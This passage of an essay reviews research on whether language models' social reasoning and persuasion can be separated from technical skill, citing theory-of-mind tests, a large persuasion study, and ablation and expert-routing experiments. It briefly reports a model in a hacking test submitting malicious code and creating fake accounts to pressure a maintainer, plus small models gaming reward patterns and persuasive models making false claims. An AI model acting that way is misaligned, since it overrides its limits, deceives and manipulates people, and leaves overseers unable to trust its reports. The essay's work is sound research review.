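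This supports the view that understanding people is general ability applied to people, but Zhou and colleagues urge caution because only about 300 of the questions, less than 2%, involved modelling minds. Under their method, a question at level 4 for modelling minds could also demand up to level 4 on every other scale. A model could therefore get a higher social score by following a complicated story more carefully, without understanding people any better. Written social tests for humans have the same weakness.

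### Tests of theory of mind

Strachan and colleagues, who reproduced the story about Jill's curtains, gave tests of this kind to both language models and people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs and indirect requests, but it did badly on the Faux Pas Test. It tended to reply that the story didn't say whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it answered correctly. A weaker model, LLaMA2-70B, scored higher than people on the same test, apparently because it tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. A model's answering habits can therefore make it look much worse or much better at understanding people than it is.

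More reasoning often produces better answers in mathematics, but its effect on theory of mind tasks is mixed. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), asking ordinary models to reason step by step improved their scores. When reasoning models thought for longer, however, their reasoning was more likely to break down, and limiting its length improved their scores. One might not expect this if social ability were just reasoning about people. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning.

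A long chain of reasoning may do harm because these models have practised mainly on problems with one checkable answer, and they keep looking for complications in a simple story. If so, the fault is in how developers trained them, and it doesn't show that reasoning is unsuited to understanding people.

### Whether training carries over

The best test of the deep reading is whether practising mathematics and programming makes a model better with people. The reasoning models' results in Zhou and colleagues' study suggest that it might, because developers train such models largely on mathematics and code. But these models also differed from the others in their original training and in what else they had practised, so we can't tell what caused the improvement.

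*MARO* (2026) examines whether social practice improves technical skill. Models that practised interacting in simulated societies became better at mathematics, and complex societies helped more than simple ones. The models improved only slightly on a broad test of knowledge. These results suggest that social and technical skill have something in common, though it may be as basic as following instructions and keeping track of several facts.

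Training models directly on social tasks can fail to give them general social skill. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes small models trained with rewards for correct answers to theory of mind questions. Their scores rose, but the improvement did not carry over even to the same kind of question in a new format. The models had learned to exploit accidental patterns in the training questions. After long training, some did better on the harder questions than on the easier ones, which is hard to explain if they had learned to understand minds.

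A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on mathematics and code and another copy on the same amount of unrelated material, then give both social tests unlike anything in their training. If the copy trained on mathematics and code did better, that would be evidence that technical training also improves social skill. The result might still depend on how much the model already knew about people.

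### What makes a model persuasive

Influence is easier to measure than understanding, because researchers can check whether people change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments with 19 language models and 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

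Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with an extra 1.59 points of opinion change. But two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size and had different post-training differed by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, gaining that much from scale would take about 160 times as much computation. Among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size and persuasiveness were not reliably linked.

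Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. In one method, a model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, as high as the older version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made almost no difference.

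According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Hackenburg thinks this shows that very small models can be as persuasive as huge ones. That is true of the whole system, but the second model was a version of GPT-4o that had learned from more than 56,000 conversations how people's opinions change. The small model relied on a large model's judgement about people, so this is poor evidence that a machine can persuade well without social ability.

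Other results fit that idea better. Telling the models to provide lots of facts and evidence worked best, producing 10.6 points of change, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging. Giving the models information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

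The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by producing relevant claims quickly, which is closer to technical ability than to understanding the other person. Many of the claims were wrong, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An engineering machine could persuade its reviewers in the same way, although they would have more time to check its claims than someone in a nine-minute chat.

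Understanding the listener may still have helped. A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, perhaps because the model could answer each person's objections. The study shows how models can move opinions on political issues, but its participants had little reason to be suspicious, so it doesn't show how well models could keep up a deception against someone watching for it.

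The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

### Models that grew up on human text

Even a perfect correlation between technical and social scores in today's models would leave the main question open, because these models learned from human writing. Kearns points out that text from the internet is the product of human thinking, including political argument and mathematical reasoning. Representing what each person believes and wants helps a model predict how someone will reply to an angry email. It also helps a model predict much technical writing. When someone on an engineering forum asks why a pump keeps failing, a good answer often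 begins by working out what they have misunderstood.

Developers then usually have people compare the models' answers, and train the models to give more of the kind those people prefer. This gives the models direct practice at pleasing their judges, and with it the kind of information that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep from their transit designer.

Technical and social scores could therefore rise together because both come from training on more and better text. All the models were trained on text, so comparing them can't show what a machine trained without it would be like.

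A machine could learn engineering from sources other than human text, such as simulations, measurements of real structures and computer-checked proofs. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. But the rules of Go never change, and nobody knows whether a machine could learn an engineer's whole job without human text.

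If someone built such a machine, the most informative test would be to give it a modest amount of information about people and see how fast it learned to predict them. If it soon predicted its reviewers well, it had previously lacked only information about them.

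## Whether social reasoning can be separated inside a language model

Even if technical and social scores rise together across models, a single model might use different parts for mathematics and for understanding people. Researchers can test this by damaging parts of it and seeing which skills it loses, much as neuropsychologists study patients after a stroke or brain injury.

Researchers first give the model theory of mind questions and find the units that are most active, or the units or parameters that most influence the answers. They disable these, for example by setting them to zero, and test the model again on social questions, mathematics, code and ordinary language. For comparison, they also disable the same number of randomly chosen units. If random damage lowers the social scores just as much, the chosen units have no special role in social reasoning. If damage to the chosen units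 lowers every score, they probably do something general, such as reading.

A stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied, but a researcher studying a language model can choose exactly which units to disable, then restore them and try again. The researcher also knows the model's scores before the damage, whereas neuropsychologists usually have to estimate a patient's earlier scores.

### Tests borrowed from brain imaging

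In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) located units in language models with the same tests that neuroscientists use to locate areas of the brain. To find language units, they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences, which is about 1,300 in a model with 131,072 units.

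To find theory of mind units, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Autism research makes the same contrast with its false-belief and camera tasks. To find reasoning units, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic.

Disabling the language units badly damaged the language of all ten models. For example, an intact copy of Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and so did a copy with random damage. Without its language units, the model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

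The other results were mixed. In just four of ten models, disabling the theory of mind units lowered scores on questions about people's beliefs more than random damage did. Disabling the reasoning units had the expected effect on mathematics in only three. One small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, seemed to have specialised reasoning units but no specialised theory of mind units.

The other six models may still have theory of mind units that the test missed. Ten stories of each kind may be too few to find them reliably. AlKhamissi's group later cited Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, on this problem. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. The main comparison was with random damage, so even the four positive results don't show that the models could lose their theory of mind units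 and still do mathematics.

### Damage to a few parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for individual parameters that matter for theory of mind. When a model has finished training, a small change δ in one parameter raises its error by roughly

½hδ²

where h measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the parameter's current value. Wu and colleagues estimated h for each parameter from theory of mind questions and selected the parameters with the highest values. They then dropped any that were also important for predicting ordinary web text, and replaced each of the rest with an average value. Damaging as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to lower the scores. Random damage had no such effect.

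In one of the test stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She doesn't look inside, and the model has to fill in what she tells a friend she has found. In the control stories, nothing misleads Sam, for example because she has opened the bag. Damage that affected only the ability to represent mistaken beliefs should not change the model's answers to these control stories.

The table shows percentages of correct answers, calculated from Wu and colleagues' published scores. The first row is the average for 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

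| | False belief, before | False belief, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 41 | 32 | 63 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73 | 35 | 62 | 52 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39 | 39 | 73 | 51 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67 | 68 | 60 | 62 |

On average, the models lost about a fifth of their correct answers to both kinds of question, so the damage was not specific to false beliefs. Qwen2-7B shows the opposite pattern to the Llama model in the second row, which on its own might suggest that the Llama model had special parameters for false beliefs. Picking out striking models could mislead researchers just as picking out striking patients can. Wu and colleagues tried several amounts of damage on each model and reported the most harmful, which probably exaggerates the losses.

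The damage also impaired other skills. Most of the models did worse on an exam covering 57 subjects, and they became worse at copying passages, especially long ones. Their ability to predict ordinary text declined less. For the Llama model in the table, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) rose from 7.2 to 8.4.

Wu and colleagues trace these losses to the mechanism that most of the models use to encode each word's position in a text. Jamba doesn't use this mechanism, and its scores did not fall. A model that can't track word positions may confuse what Sam read with what was in the bag, but it may also confuse the pressure readings from two pumps. The parameters Wu and colleagues found are therefore necessary for stories about beliefs but not specific to social reasoning.

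### Different neurons for different kinds of reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. In one social task, for example, Ali feels joyful after winning a competition in one version and sad after losing it in the other.

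For each neuron (their word for a unit), they calculated

score = (activity on the original question − activity on the altered one) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 when Ali wins and 1 when Ali loses, and each extra point of activity shifts the model's answer by 0.5 towards "joyful". The neuron's score is then (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron that reacts to the word "won" but has no effect on the answer scores zero.

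Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on a different task. As the model worked on the original version of a question, they replaced those neurons' activity with the activity the same neurons had on the altered version. Without this replacement, the models answered both versions correctly in an average of 81% to 85% of pairs, depending on the kind of task. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

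| Neurons disrupted | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The formal reasoning neurons are clearly specialised. The evidence is weakest for the social neurons, because chance could explain the difference between 7.9 and 2.0. Disrupting the neurons for other kinds of task lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, and chance could also explain the difference between that loss and 7.9. The nine social tasks also shared fewer important neurons than the formal tasks did, which resembles the weak correlations between social tests in people.

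Many of the social tasks are also easy. A model can often answer by detecting whether an event is pleasant or unpleasant. One question in the belief task is whether Ali believes a candle is in the bakery after seeing it there. Neurons that distinguish pleasant events from unpleasant ones may matter for most of these tasks but be of little use for maintaining a deception.

The apparent separation could also come from vocabulary, because the social tasks mention people and feelings, while the physical ones mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an early model that represents the meanings of such words but failed the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary probably does not explain the whole pattern.

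How separate the skills look depends on how many neurons the researchers disrupt. In one model, disrupting the top 0.1% lowered scores by 18.3 points on tasks of the same kind and by 2.0 points on others. Disrupting the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively. The models therefore seem to have small groups of highly specialised neurons and many more that several kinds of reasoning share.

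Nobody designed these models to have specialised neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation develops because it stops different calculations from interfering with each other and new learning in one area from overwriting old learning in another. Plaut's much smaller reading network also developed its specialised parts through general learning.

Other work suggests that the parts of a model that handle theory of mind also do other jobs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models integrate theory of mind with working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as when a friend remarks that the room is hot. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on such a task to general mechanisms for detecting divergence. Such mechanisms could detect both that Sally's belief differs from the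 ball's real location and that a gauge reading differs from the real pressure, so removing them might weaken a model's engineering ability as well as its social reasoning.

### Models built with separate experts

Another approach is to build the separation into the model. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, started with small language models already trained on large amounts of text. They made four copies of every layer, to become experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. In each layer, a router sends each word, or part of a word, to one expert.

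The researchers trained the model in three stages. They first used 3,055 worked examples, split about equally among logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Another model, GPT-4o, had labelled each sentence with the expert that should handle it, and only that expert's copy learned to process it fully. Next, they trained the router on the same examples while keeping everything else fixed. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels, and the experts largely kept their specialities. The router's tendency to choose the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence was about mental states.

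The design caused little loss of performance. One version, built on a 360-million-parameter model, solved 16.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 15.0% for an undivided model trained on the same data.

The researchers then removed one expert at a time from models based on Llama:

- Without the logic expert, scores on two mathematics tests fell sharply.
- Without the social expert, scores on the same tests rose slightly, perhaps because it had been interfering with the logic expert.
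- Without the language expert, scores fell on most tests of every kind.
- On broader exams, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert, while others depended on several.

So these models can do mathematics at least as well without their social expert. But none of the four main benchmarks was chiefly a test of theory of mind, so the results don't show how much understanding of people the models lost. When AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the brain-imaging test for theory of mind to the models, the units it picked out were not clearly concentrated in the social expert, though the match was better in the larger model.

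All four experts also began as identical copies of layers already trained on human text. The logic expert therefore started with whatever its original layer contributed to understanding people. Later training may not have erased this, so removing the social expert may leave some of the model's ability to understand people in place.

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) extends the approach to six experts, including one for numerical processing and one for social processing, and compares each with an area of the brain. A closer match with the brain makes the experts more interesting as models of human thinking, but it doesn't show that a machine built for engineering could work without the social expert.

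### Losing a score and losing the knowledge

A damaged model may give wrong answers even though it still has the knowledge it needs, because the damage may only have disrupted how it reads a question or chooses an answer. Even undamaged, GPT-4 gave wrong answers on the Faux Pas Test despite having the knowledge it needed.

One way to check whether the damage removed the model's social knowledge is to give it a few dozen social examples. If its score quickly returns to the old level, while a model that never learned much about people still scores poorly after the same examples, most of the knowledge probably survived. For safety, how well the model recovers matters more than its score just after the damage, because a machine that works with people will keep receiving examples.

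Even if the damage removed the model's social knowledge and left its engineering ability intact, this would show only that the finished model doesn't need that knowledge to do engineering. The model might still have needed it to learn engineering. The same limit applies to evidence from patients injured as adults.

An experiment on training data would test the question more directly. Researchers could train three models of the same size from scratch. The first would learn from an ordinary mixture of text. For the second, they would replace passages about what people think, feel and want with technical text. For the third, they would replace the same amount of randomly chosen text with the same technical text. If the second model matched the third at engineering but did much worse on unfamiliar social tests, technical skill would not require much learning about people. If the second model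 was also worse at engineering, the third must have learned something from the passages about people that is needed for engineering.

Removing the passages is the hard part. If a tenth of a 10-trillion-word collection is about people's thoughts and wishes, a filter that catches 99% of those words still leaves 10 billion, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. Technical writing, such as manuals and bug reports, also contains information about people.

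Researchers could combine the two approaches by dividing a model into experts from the start, letting only the social expert learn from passages about people, and deleting that expert after training. This would remove much more of what the model had learned about people than deleting the social expert does in the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, where the experts were separated only after the original model had been trained. But the other experts would still learn about people from any passages the researchers failed to label.
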